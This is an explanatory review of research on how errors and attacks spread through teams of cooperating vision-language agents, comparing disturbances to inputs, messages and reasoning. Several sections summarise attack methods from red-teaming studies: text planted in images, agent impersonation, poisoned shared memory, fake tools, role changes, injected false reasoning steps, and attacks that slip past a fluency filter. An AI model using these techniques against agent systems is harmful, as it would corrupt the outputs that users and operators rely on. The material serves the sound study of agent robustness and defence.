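# How errors spread between cooperating vision-language agents when inputs or messages are disturbed

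## What is a team of vision-language agents, and where can an error enter it?

A team of vision-language agents is a group of AI models that can process both images and text and that exchange messages while working on one task. It might answer questions about a photograph, interpret a medical scan or steer several cars through the same junction. Researchers build teams because one model may catch what another misses, or because no single model is good at every part of the job. An error can enter when an agent misreads an input, such as a road sign, and passes the misreading on. It can also enter when someone tampers with a message, which can mislead agents whose own view of the scene was good. Much of the controlled research on how errors spread uses teams that handle only text, so it matters which kind of team produced each result.

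### Models, agents and teams

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector based on the others, so that a grey patch can be represented as road rather than sky. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. The language model processes them much as it processes text tokens, which are the words and word fragments of a prompt.

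*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. The model then averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain, and those go into the prompt. Each token therefore covers a block of roughly 56 by 56 pixels and can hold little detail about a distant sign. Other models compress images differently. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two group of visual features into one token, and the four models that *CoVeR* (2026) lists use between 196 and 729 tokens per image or video frame. In the Qwen 2.5 models, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the patch vectors join the language model's context like any other token. A word painted on a wall in the photo thus reaches the language model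 through the same sequence as a word that the user typed, so an attacker can try to insert an instruction through the image.

Definitions of an agent differ. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, reserve the word for systems that repeatedly plan a step, act with the available tools and observe the outcome. Most experiments on teams use a looser definition, in which an agent is a model with a role and instructions, often with memory and tools, that acts or sends messages. In some set-ups it answers only once. The looser definition is more useful here because most of the evidence comes from agents of that kind. A team is two or more agents that exchange messages on one task, and papers usually call it a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry that, as of mid-2026,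 organisations rarely connected agents by design, with coding tools the main exception.

Some teams split perception and reasoning between two models. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small VLM, the "perceiver", with a text-only "reasoner". The reasoner asks about the image, the perceiver replies, and after at most five turns the perceiver gives the final answer. With DeepSeek-R1 as reasoner, the pair scored 72.7% on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about charts and diagrams. The fine-tuned perceiver scored 67.7% alone, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1% without the image. However, the reasoner has access to the image only through the perceiver's words. *Latent-Lens* (2026) includes a more extreme version, in which a text-only model receives a vision model's reply and is told to answer from it.

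Other teams have specialist agents that report to a coordinator. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a team, with a master agent and six subordinates for jobs such as object detection, image segmentation and coding.

Agents of equal standing can also debate. In the usual procedure, which *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) uses as a baseline, every agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasons and revises its own over one or more rounds. A majority vote or a separate judge model decides the final answer. Cars can also cooperate as equals. In the simulated system described in *LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each car turns its front-camera view into a text message of under two kilobytes and sends it to nearby cars. The message covers the scene, the objects in it and the car's intentions.

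These arrangements differ in whether the recipient of a message can check it, which matters a great deal for error. Debaters who all have the same photo can look at it again, but a text-only reasoner has no image to check, and a car cannot verify a report about a street its camera does not cover. *MESA* (2026) makes the general point that a team's design determines what information each agent has and whether it can verify an incoming message independently.

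An agent's message loses some information even when the agent is honest. In *AIM*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) had multimodal agents debate questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and varied what the agents exchanged. Accuracy was 68.9% with text alone, 71.2% with cropped regions of the image alone, and 77.6% with both. Sending only a region's coordinates, without the picture inside it, cut accuracy substantially.

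### Where a disturbance can enter

A little notation keeps the possibilities apart. Write the output of agent *i* as

yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, mᵢ)

where xᵢ is the agent's own input (image, question, instructions) and mᵢ is the set of messages it reads, that is, the outputs of the agents linked to it. In a debate the messages come from the previous round. An agent that reads nobody has an empty mᵢ. A disturbance can strike either argument:

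yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ + δ, mᵢ)  or  yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, mᵢ + ε)

The plus sign stands for any change, including replacing a whole message. Zhou and colleagues use a similar scheme for their coordinator team and add a third point of entry, inside fᵢ, where an attacker tampers with the agent's intermediate reasoning.

An *input perturbation* (δ) changes the image, question or instructions before an agent processes them. Many perturbations are accidental. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for single robot-control models, not teams, includes motion blur, compression, shadow, occlusion, ambiguous instructions and speech-recognition errors. Deliberate attacks can look similar. Zhou and colleagues overlaid misleading text on photographs, edited their content and altered the accompanying question.

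A *response perturbation* (ε) changes what an agent says before other agents read it. Software can truncate a message, lose it or deliver an outdated copy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that injected faults into messages between agents over 29,000 runs, in which 21% of the failures produced no immediate signal. Attackers can also perturb responses, but they need access to the channel to replace a correct answer with a false one or impersonate a trusted agent.

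Many bad messages involve no perturbation. *AgentAsk* (2025), an audit of 824 execution logs, traced most errors to agents that failed to do their own part accurately or handed over incomplete information. These messages may affect the recipient in the same way as perturbed ones, but protecting the channel would not have helped because the sender made the error.

To isolate the effect of a perturbed response, an experimenter needs to control its exact wording. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced selected responses of text-only agents with a fixed biased decision and justification. They ran each team with and without the replacement, using the same random seeds. Instructing an agent to be biased gives less control, because the model may weaken the bias or refuse.

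### Who reads whom

The communication structure, or topology, is the graph of which agent reads whose messages. In the table, an arrow from A to B means that B reads A's messages, and a double arrow means that each reads the other's.

| Structure | Who reads whom | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads only the one before it | A → B → C |
| Circle (ring, cycle) | A chain whose last agent reports back to the first | A → B → C → A |
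| Star | A central agent exchanges messages with all the others, who do not read one another | A ↔ B, A ↔ C, A ↔ D |
| Hierarchy (tree) | Agents report to a supervisor, who reports to someone higher | D → B, E → B, B → A, C → A |
| Mesh | Each agent reads several others, without a centre | A ↔ B, A ↔ C, B ↔ C, B ↔ D, C ↔ D |

A mesh with every possible link is "fully connected". Papers do not use these names consistently, and two teams with the same graph can behave differently because the graph doesn't specify who speaks when or who decides. Chataigner and colleagues specify the graph, the speaking order and the decision rule for their teams of five agents. In their chain, the fifth agent's answer is final. In their circle, the first agent answers again after reading the fifth agent's answer. In their star, the central agent speaks first, hears back from the other four and then decides.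 The mesh and fully connected teams vote after three rounds.

A link between two agents also does not guarantee that one influences the other. *MESA* points out that the graph specifies only which messages are possible, and that what reaches the final output depends on the run. The graph's structure affects how far a corrupted message spreads but does not fully determine it.

### Passed on, or shared from the start

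Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must read the speed limit from a street photo. The sign says 30.

In one version, the camera shook, and all three agents receive the same blurred photo. Each reads 80, so the team votes for 80. The messages between the agents did not cause this error. It is a *common-cause error*, in which several agents make the same mistake because they share a bad input or the same model.

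In the other version, the photo is sharp. A answers first and correctly says 30, but an attacker changes the message to 80 before B and C read it. Both trust the message and answer 80. Even if the vote counts A's original answer, 80 wins two to one. B and C have made a *transmitted error*, an error that an agent makes because it read another agent's wrong message.

Both cases end in the same answer with the same apparent consensus, but they need almost entirely different remedies. For the blurred photo, the team needs another frame, a better camera or permission to say that the sign is illegible. Authenticating the messages would not help, and a fourth agent with the same photo would probably add a fourth vote for 80. For the altered message, a better camera would not help, but the team can protect the channel, have B and C answer before they read A's message, or make them check A's claim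 against the photo. Cutting the links and asking each agent again tells the two cases apart, because the agents will still answer 80 from the blurred photo but will now answer 30 from the sharp one.

Whether a perturbation affects an input or a response does not determine whether the resulting error is common-cause or transmitted. If only A's photo is blurred, and B and C adopt A's misreading despite having sharp photos, an input perturbation has produced a transmitted error. This makes some published counts harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues label an error "systemic" when several agents give the same or mutually consistent wrong outputs, and 58.8% of the errors under their attacks on images and questions fell into that class. That percentage does not show how many of the agents would have gone wrong alone.

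Voting protects a team less when one fault can mislead several voters. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, ask how many separate faults are needed to affect enough voters to carry a decision. If a decision needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of them rely on the same outdated data feed, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers can never raise that number while the threshold stays at three, and neither does using a different model for each reviewer if they still share the evidence. He and Yu support this with proofs and simulations rather than trials with VLMs, but the same reasoning applies directly to several agents looking at one photo.

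The shared cause can also be the model itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options, so a team gains very little by using one to check the other.

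*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a compact way to put a price on this. With probability ρ the agents are all right or all wrong together; otherwise they err independently. For three agents that are each right with probability *p*, a majority vote is right with probability

ρp + (1 − ρ)(p³ + 3p²(1 − p))

If three agents are each correct with probability *p* = 0.8, their majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent (ρ = 0). Accuracy falls to 84.8% at ρ = 0.5 and to 80% at ρ = 1, where the two extra agents contribute nothing. These differences arise without any communication. To attribute a team's errors to its messages, a study therefore has to measure how the same agents perform on the same inputs without messages.

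### Measuring the damage

*Clean accuracy* is the share of tasks that a team solves without disturbance. The *accuracy drop* is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the disturbance, in percentage points, and the *relative drop* is the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues manipulated images and questions, accuracy in one configuration of the team they attacked fell from 58.99% to 29.45%, a drop of 29.5 points and a relative drop of 50%. A team that started at 90% and lost the same 29.5 points would have a relative drop of only 33%. A statement that accuracy "fell by 30%" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the type of drop and the clean accuracy.

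The *attack success rate* is the share of tasks solved without disturbance that fail once the disturbance is applied. It can differ from the relative drop in accuracy because a disturbance can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a team solves 60 of 100 tasks when undisturbed. The disturbance makes it fail 30 of those 60 and, by luck, solve 10 of the other 40. Accuracy falls by 20 points to 40%, a relative drop of 33%, while the attack success rate is 30 of 60, or 50%.

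Chataigner and colleagues found such offsetting changes in a text-only chain built on the model Gemma-4-12B. The chain looked robust on a standard measure of fairness between men and women, yet the injected response had flipped the final decision in up to 20% of cases. They therefore also count how often a decision changes in either direction. This count needs its own baseline, because several of their models changed some answers between two undisturbed runs.

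## Which disturbances damage a team most: those to inputs, messages or reasoning?

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for vision-language teams. They attacked one team's inputs, messages and reasoning, and attacks on reasoning did the most damage on average. However, the difference was small compared with the damage every kind of attack did, it reversed in some configurations, and the attacks were not equally strong. Experiments with accidental faults, nearly all on text-based agents, give no stable ranking either. In those experiments, the type of disturbance mattered less than whether the team could get the lost information elsewhere and whether anything signalled that it was missing.

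### One team and ten attacks

Zhou and colleagues, who call their framework HAM³, attacked a team in which a master agent delegates to six specialists with 13 tools between them. Their *Supplementary Materials* (2026) list tools that describe a photo in words, transcribe the text in it, answer questions about it or return a depth map, so the agents get much of their information about an image from other programs' output.

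The tasks were 5,984 questions about photographs from GQA. The team ran on five models in turn: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, GLM-4V-Plus, o1-mini and GPT-4o, all of them far behind the best models of late 2026. Within a run, every agent followed the same reasoning procedure:

- In *ReAct*, an agent alternates between a step of written reasoning and an action, such as a tool call, and reads the result before its next step.
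- In *Plan-and-Solve*, it writes a complete plan first and then carries it out.
- In *Reflexion*, it reviews its own attempt in writing, keeps the review in memory and tries again.

HAM³ models a specialist's work on an input x as three nested stages:

o = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

Here f₁ is perception, f₂ communication and f₃ reasoning. The master agent has no perception stage of its own and starts from the specialists' outputs, which a function Φ combines:

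o = f₃(f₂(Φ(o₁, …, o₆)))

An attack can disturb any stage of any agent. Reasoning might be the weakest point because it comes last. A later stage may repair an error of perception, but no later stage in the same agent can correct an error of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues tested ten attacks. Perception attacks alter the image, the question or both. Communication attacks impersonate agents, plant false history in shared memory, give several agents the same hostile instruction, or block the team by making agents wait for one another. Reasoning attacks substitute fake tools, change an agent's role or insert false steps into its written reasoning.

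These layers do not correspond exactly to the distinction between input and response perturbations. The shared hostile instruction and the changed role both edit an agent's standing instructions, but HAM³ classes the first as an attack on communication and the second as an attack on reasoning. A fake tool corrupts what an agent receives, so it resembles a bad input. In their text-only teams, Chataigner and colleagues replaced a single honest answer with a false one without altering the agent that sent it. None of the ten attacks in HAM³ does this, so the paper offers little evidence on the simplest kind of response perturbation.

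### Reasoning attacks lead on average, with exceptions

The table gives the share of tasks the team solved without an attack and under attacks on each layer. The paper does not state which of the five models these rates belong to.

| Procedure | No attack | Perception | Communication | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.99% | 29.45% | 27.58% | 23.55% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 60.88% | 34.59% | 31.99% | 27.58% |
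| Reflexion | 61.35% | 33.18% | 31.43% | 30.64% |

In every row, attacks on reasoning did the most damage and attacks on perception the least. The paper describes ReAct's decline under reasoning attacks as "up to 35%", but that is 35 percentage points, a relative drop of 60%. The differences between layers were much smaller than the drops. Every kind of attack lowered the success rate by 26 to 35 points, while the gap between perception and reasoning was 7 points with Plan-and-Solve, 6 with ReAct and 2.5 with Reflexion. A team using Reflexion lost about half its successes whichever layer was attacked.

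Success rates for individual attacks are less consistent. The highest, 78.3%, came from inserting false reasoning steps into a ReAct team on Qwen-7B. On that team, the best communication attack, blocking, reached 65.0%, and the best perception attack, which altered both image and question, reached 60.8%. A reasoning attack was strongest in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and procedure in Zhou and colleagues' table, although they write that reasoning attacks had the highest success rate "across all settings". The exceptions are the Plan-and-Solve teams on the two Qwen models. In the Plan-and-Solve team on Qwen-7B, blocking succeeded in 71.8% of cases, fake tools in 69.5% and false reasoning steps in 69.2%.

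The paper also overstates blocking's lead over the other communication attacks on that same Plan-and-Solve team, though blocking is still the strongest. According to the text, blocking is about 28 points above the shared hostile instruction and 15 above the polluted memory. The table lists those two attacks at 56.2% and 62.5%, so the leads are 15.6 and 9.3 points.

The reasoning attacks also varied in strength. Fake tools and false reasoning steps were consistently strong, but changing an agent's role did worse than blocking in 7 of the 15 combinations. Against a ReAct team on GPT-4o, changing the role succeeded in only 39.7% of cases, less often than every perception and communication attack except altering the question.

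Zhou and colleagues removed failures they attributed to the model's own hallucinations, then averaged the results for each layer. On average, attacks on reasoning did the most damage in all 15 combinations. The averages distinguish less clearly between inputs and messages. With GPT-4o, the averages for attacks on perception and on communication never differed by more than 1.3 points.

Better models usually resisted attacks more successfully. False reasoning steps succeeded against the ReAct team in 78.3% of cases on Qwen-7B and 65.0% on GPT-4o. But with Reflexion, seven of the ten attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on o1-mini. A procedure's robustness also depends on the model. The paper calls Reflexion the most robust of the three procedures, yet on GPT-4o the Plan-and-Solve team had a lower average attack success rate than the Reflexion team at every layer.

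The table's Qwen-32B rows are weak evidence that model size helps. The table gives rates for Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B on ten attacks under three procedures, and in all 30 pairs the larger model's rate is lower by 5.1 or 5.2 points. Separate measurements of such different attacks would normally vary more than that, and the paper offers no explanation. The layer averages should show roughly the same gap, but there it is 1.6 or 1.7 points. Qwen-32B's Plan-and-Solve result is therefore hardly a second, independent case of blocking coming first.

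A small repetition on another kind of image supports the general order. The *Supplementary Materials* report six of the attacks on 60 questions about charts, with GPT-4o as the model. False reasoning steps were the strongest attack under all three procedures, at 58.3%, 53.3% and 50.0%, against 48.3%, 45.0% and 38.3% for blocking. These differences amount to only six, five and seven questions, respectively.

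Zhou and colleagues argue that corrupted reasoning does the most damage because it goes straight into the output, whereas agents can cross-check a doubtful message or work around a misread image. That may well be right, but the experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the reasoning attacks were stronger. The attacks reach different numbers of agents. An altered image enters the team once, the simplest form of message blocking involves the master agent and two specialists, and false reasoning goes to every agent the attacker selects. The attacks also differ in content, since some of the false reasoning persuades an agent that its tools are broken or that the question is unsafe to answer. A team that gives up for such a reason fails the task without being led to a wrong answer about the picture.

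A fair comparison of disturbances to inputs, messages and reasoning would use the same false claim in each. An experimenter could write "the horse is brown" into the image, one agent's message or one agent's reasoning, affect the same number of agents each time, and compare the results. HAM³ ranks ten particular attacks. The ranking is useful to an attacker who can choose among them, but much less informative about where a team is inherently weakest or about accidental disturbances.

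### Did the errors spread?

Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that local disturbances spread through collaboration. They sorted the failures into local errors, confined to one agent, and systemic errors, in which several agents give matching wrong outputs.

| Layer attacked | Local | Systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 40.9% | 58.8% |
| Communication | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| Reasoning | 41.2% | 58.4% |

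According to the abstract, systemic errors account for more than half of the successful attacks. That is true for attacks on perception and reasoning, but for attacks on communication the share is just under half.

When several agents make the same error, one may have passed it to the others, or the errors may have a common cause. Every specialist that consults an edited photo gets the same false evidence. A false instruction given to several agents at once has the same effect, and false reasoning inserted into several agents may too.

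Disturbing the messages gave the lowest share of systemic errors of any layer. If anything, this counts slightly against the propagation claim. Disturbing the messages might be expected to give the highest share if they were the main way one agent's error spread to the whole team. This is only a hint, since a blocked team often produces no answer for its agents to agree on.

Two additions to the experiment would largely settle whether messages spread the errors. The first, as in the speed-limit example, is to cut the links between agents and ask each one again. Suppose 59 of 100 failures show matching errors in the connected team. If 50 still match when the agents work apart, messages can account for only about nine. If five still match, messages account for most of them. The second is to give only one specialist the edited photo, so that any matching error would have to reach the other agents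 through messages. Such transmission is plausible, since agents can pay less attention to an image as they read more of one another's text, but the HAM³ figures do not measure it.

The main results also lack a single-model baseline, so they don't show whether GPT-4o working alone on the same edited photo would have failed more or less often than the seven-agent team. The drop in a team's success rate from about 60% to about 30% therefore measures how much damage these attacks do, but not whether working in a team increases or reduces that damage.

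### Accidental faults in prompts and messages

Accidents are mostly cruder than HAM³'s attacks. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) borrowed a method from cloud computing, where engineers deliberately break parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working. They corrupted agents' prompts, or the outputs that agents passed on, by shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them or replacing 60% with random characters. Each agent had a 20% chance of being affected. In another condition, each agent had a 30% chance of being shut down mid-task. The "compound" condition combined corrupted prompts, corrupted outputs and shutdowns, so its results cannot be attributed to corruption alone.

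The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and worked mainly with text. They built web and desktop applications, answered graduate-level science questions, and attempted GAIA, a set of questions that require using tools and sometimes interpreting an image.

Lee and colleagues' comparison is better matched than HAM³'s because it applied the same three kinds of garbling, at the same rate, to prompts in one condition and to messages in the other. They tested six existing team designs, though not every design on every benchmark, which gave 16 pairings of design and benchmark. Accuracy was lower with corrupted prompts in eight pairings and with corrupted messages in the other eight. The differences could be large in either direction. On desktop applications, the C+I design, in which agents challenge one another's outputs and an inspector corrects messages, fell from 68% to 19% with corrupted prompts but only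 to 47% with corrupted messages. On web applications, the self-revising design EvoMAC fell from 41% to 24% with corrupted prompts and to 15% with corrupted messages. Each figure averages three trials, and some results varied by more than ten points between trials, so the smaller differences mean little.

Agent shutdowns gave the lowest accuracy of the three single faults in 12 of the 16 pairings. The higher rate of shutdowns accounts for some of the difference, but the result also fits with the strong effect of blocking in HAM³, where agents likewise withheld their contributions instead of distorting them.

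A single model did very badly in these tests, scoring zero accuracy whenever it was shut down. But the tests favored teams, because Lee and colleagues required at least one affected agent in every run. The single model was therefore affected every time, while a team usually had several unaffected agents left.

Their own method, MA-Mesh, is designed to repair faults as they occur. Each agent has a proxy, an intermediary program that intercepts its output. The proxies of selected other agents then assess that output according to what their own roles require. When an architect agent submits a website design, for example, the back-end developer's proxy checks for the data formats and the front-end developer's proxy checks for the page elements. If something is missing, the architect receives the criticism and tries again. If an agent fails repeatedly or does not respond in time, a separate "meta-agent"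 replaces it with a new one. The replacement gets a revised role description and the original inputs, but none of its predecessor's history, so that it does not inherit the corruption.

On desktop applications, MA-Mesh's accuracy was 75% without faults, 65% with corrupted prompts and 68% with corrupted messages. In the compound condition it was 66%, compared with 2% for C+I. Detection alone does not explain the advantage. When messages were corrupted, C+I identified 86% of the affected agents and MA-Mesh 82%, yet MA-Mesh's accuracy was 20 points higher. On web applications in the compound condition, MA-Mesh's accuracy fell from 50% to 18% without peer assessments, to 4% without replacement and to zero without the proxies.

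Part of the benefit comes from the assessments catching ordinary mistakes. On the same web tasks without injected faults, removing the proxies lowered accuracy from 60% to 46%. The method assumes that the proxies and the meta-agent keep working. Lee and colleagues rely on the underlying infrastructure to handle failures of these components, which is reasonable for crashes but not for an attacker who can reach them.

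### Whether the information can be recovered

The location of a fault can still matter even if disturbing prompts and disturbing messages do similar damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than HAM³, injected 15,882 faults into text-based teams and recorded which stage of the work each one hit. It found no fixed order of severity among the stages. The damage depended on whether the team could still obtain the affected information afterwards.

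Their clearest example comes from web administration tasks that the teams solved when undisturbed. A chain of agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash still solved 91% of these tasks after losing a work request and 72% after losing a tool result, but none after losing the evidence on its way to the final checks. An agent that loses a tool result is still in the middle of a loop and may look at the page again. The execution logs cover 110 runs that lost a tool result. In 82 of them the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no further table failed. The evidence is handed over after the browsing has finished, and no agent made another tool call after that point. A team with a second route for the same evidence still solved 94% of the tasks.

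The most harmful type of fault also changed with the task. In a team with that second route, altered content made 99.6% of online shopping tasks fail, and missing content 53%. On software repairs, the failure rates were 3.1% for altered content and 100% for missing content. Some of this difference comes from how runs were marked. On tasks that require evidence, a run with a correct answer could fail because supporting fields were missing, so a 100% failure rate does not mean that the team always reached a wrong conclusion.

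The same principle suggests that a garbled image description would do less harm to an agent that can also see the image, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Which input, and how it is wrong

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of agent input. It tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, each working as a single agent. Each agent has four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedure for the job, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of its tools. Each source can have something missing, superfluous or incorrect, which makes 12 kinds of disturbance. A second model checked that every altered task still had a solution.

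Each model attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which tests long sequences of operations in ordinary software. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative drop of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative drop of 26.4%. Averaging the ten models' individual relative drops on Toolathlon instead gives about 30%, because some of the lowest-scoring models lost the largest proportion of their scores.

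Undisturbed scores predicted these losses poorly. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest undisturbed score, 88, but fell to 47. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84 to 80. More capable models tended to lose less, as in HAM³, but the association was weak and not statistically significant with ten models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that where information is corrupted matters more than how, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. For each kind of disturbance, they ranked 75 combinations of model and task by how much performance suffered, then correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.45 for two disturbances with the same source and 0.37 for two of the same type, such as a missing fact in the request and a missing fact in the tool description. The difference is 0.08 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.15). Disturbances that shared neither source nor type correlated at 0.39,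 so most of the similarity is unrelated to either.

The correlations also concern which tasks suffer, not how much. The most damaging source and type of disturbance both depended on the benchmark. On APEX-Agents, the written procedure was the most damaging source of faults, and superfluous material was the most damaging type. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of source and type. The experiment had no messages between agents, so it doesn't show that inputs matter more than messages in a team.

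### Faults that give no sign

Several of these experiments suggest that how noticeable a fault is matters across inputs, messages and reasoning. *When Messages Go Wrong* counted a failure as silent if the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop. None of the failures was silent when the evidence never arrived, compared with 26% when it arrived with altered content and 76% when it arrived in valid form with parts missing. An agent that receives nothing has a reason to stop or ask again, which a well-formed but incomplete message doesn't give it.

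Xu and colleagues found something similar with tools, although they tested only one model, Hunyuan-3-High, with 67 alterations. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered the success rate by about five points, while rewriting a real tool's description, a much smaller edit, lowered it by 21. A misdescribed tool still runs when the agent calls it, so the agent doesn't get the error that a missing tool would produce.

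A filter that looks for odd language is little help against faults of this kind. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Zhou and colleagues report a trial of ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, on 400 attacked tasks. It intervened 470 times but removed none of the attackers' words. It also removed file paths and other terms that the agents needed, which crashed 6.5% of the runs. Altered images may pass a comparable check. When HAM³ edited an image and its question together, the average similarity between them rose from 15.8% to 20.4%, so a test for mismatches between the two would not have detected the edits.

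Agents also do not reliably detect disturbances themselves. Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed the disturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a value or conclusion as possibly wrong, and it did not flag possible changes to its instructions, context or tools in any of the 30.

In one task, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The correct answer is 5,871.6 million dollars, the target's earnings of 466 million multiplied by the difference between two valuation multiples, 17.1 and 4.5. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, though it still appeared twice in the slides the agent had. The agent multiplied 466 by 4.5 and reported 2,097 million, without searching the slides for the missing number or asking for it. In 13 of the 30 failures, the agent's first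 visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into its answer, which in a team would be the next agent's input.

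## Why does one agent's visual mistake grow as others build on it?

When one agent misdescribes an image, its description enters the next agent's prompt, and the next agent may rely on it more than on the image. If the second agent repeats the mistake, the third reads two messages that agree. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, call this "multi-agent visual hallucination snowballing". In teams of small VLMs, they found that agents gave the image less attention with each turn, and that passing some of the image's tokens from agent to agent improved the answers. However, their experiments do not show how much of the snowballing comes from false messages and how much from the amount of text. Attention to an image also falls when a single model writes at length.

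### From one wrong description to several

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. For one agent's hallucination to snowball, later agents must accept it. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a team must decide whether a photo of a cat on a sink contains a toothbrush. The first agent lists the cat, the taps, a tissue holder and a mirror, and answers no. If the second agent relies on this list, it will also answer no, and the third will then read two answers of no. In the run that Yu and colleagues report, which used their remedy, the second agent noticed small brush-shaped objects by the sink and corrected the answer.

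Every agent in these teams receives the image as well as the messages, so each could check the messages against the image. Yu and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the models process images, though agents may also defer to one another for social reasons, such as the size of a majority.

### Attention to the image, turn by turn

A VLM processes its input in a stack of layers. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the 2024 model that Yu and colleagues studied most closely, has 32. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens. The model scores how relevant those tokens are and converts the scores into attention weights, which add up to one and determine how much information the token takes from each. Because the total is fixed, the vision tokens can gain attention only if other tokens lose it.

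Yu and colleagues measured how much attention went to vision tokens on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photo. In each "agent turn", one agent makes a complete pass over the task, so the first turn is equivalent to a single model working alone. The share of attention on vision tokens fell from 0.165 in the first turn to 0.099 in the tenth and 0.063 in the twentieth, a 62% drop overall. Most of the lost attention went to "instruction" tokens, which include the text from earlier agents. Five other VLMs showed the same trend.

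The fall was largest in the middle layers, at 60%, compared with 21% in the first layer and 30% in the last. VLMs combine visual and textual information mainly in the middle layers.

Attention to some vision tokens peaks in the middle layers and is low in the early and final ones. Yu and colleagues call these tokens "unimodal" and found that they mostly cover the part of the image that the question concerns. They made up 1.22% of vision tokens in the first turn and 0.10% in the twentieth. This drop is not really separate evidence from the fall in attention to the whole image, because a token counts as unimodal only if its peak exceeds a set threshold, and fewer peaks reach it when overall attention falls.

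To test whether these tokens matter, Yu and colleagues set the internal vectors of selected vision tokens to zero and repeated the POPE questions. With no vectors zeroed, the model answered 85.2% of the questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy when vectors were zeroed in the middle layers.

| Tokens deleted | A quarter of the group | The whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Unimodal | 52.9% | 25.3% |
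| Randomly chosen | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| Attention rises through the layers | 79.4% | 52.3% |
| Attention falls through the layers | 78.3% | 52.9% |
| Constantly low attention | 84.3% | 78.3% |

Deleting a quarter of any group in the shallow layers lowered the score by at least 30 points, while no deletion in the deep layers lowered it by more than four.

The unimodal tokens clearly matter, but an accuracy of 25.3% is well below the roughly 50% a model would get by guessing on yes-or-no questions without seeing the image. Deleting the tokens must therefore have disrupted the model's ability to answer as well as its view of the image. The test also involved no messages, so it cannot show that losing these tokens over 20 turns causes a team's mistakes.

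The teams got worse with more turns. In the most densely connected structure, performance began to decline at about five turns, and by the twentieth turn the teams did worse than a single agent.

### A score for how far a hallucination travels

Yu and colleagues devised a snowballing score that combines how serious hallucinations are with how far they spread:

HS = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ / (1 + exp(D/2 − dᵢ))

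N is the number of agents, and hᵢ is the severity of a hallucination, rated by GPT-5 from 0 to 100. dᵢ is the distance the hallucination has travelled, and D is the total distance in the team. The formula gives a weight near zero to an error that stays close to its origin, one half to an error that gets halfway, and nearly one to an error that crosses a large team. If D is 10, a hallucination of severity 60 adds 2.8 to the sum after two steps and 57 after eight.

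The study compared four structures without a central agent. Linear teams form a chain. In layered teams, agents send messages only to the next layer, and in random teams, the links are random. The name "circular" is misleading, because the circular team is a fully connected mesh, not a ring. The table gives results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on POPE and on HallBench, a harder set of questions written by human experts. Lower snowballing scores and higher benchmark scores are better.

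| Structure | Snowballing, POPE | Benchmark score, POPE | Snowballing, HallBench | Benchmark score, HallBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 21.5 | 87.0 | 36.4 | 49.5 |
| Random | 23.4 | 90.4 | 42.5 | 55.4 |
| Linear | 25.7 | 88.6 | 40.2 | 52.9 |
| Circular | 29.1 | 91.0 | 47.4 | 53.1 |

Structures with less snowballing generally had worse benchmark results. The layered team had the least snowballing but the worst result on seven of the eight benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, while the circular team had the most snowballing and the best result on seven. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the circular team led on only two benchmarks, but the layered team again came last on seven.

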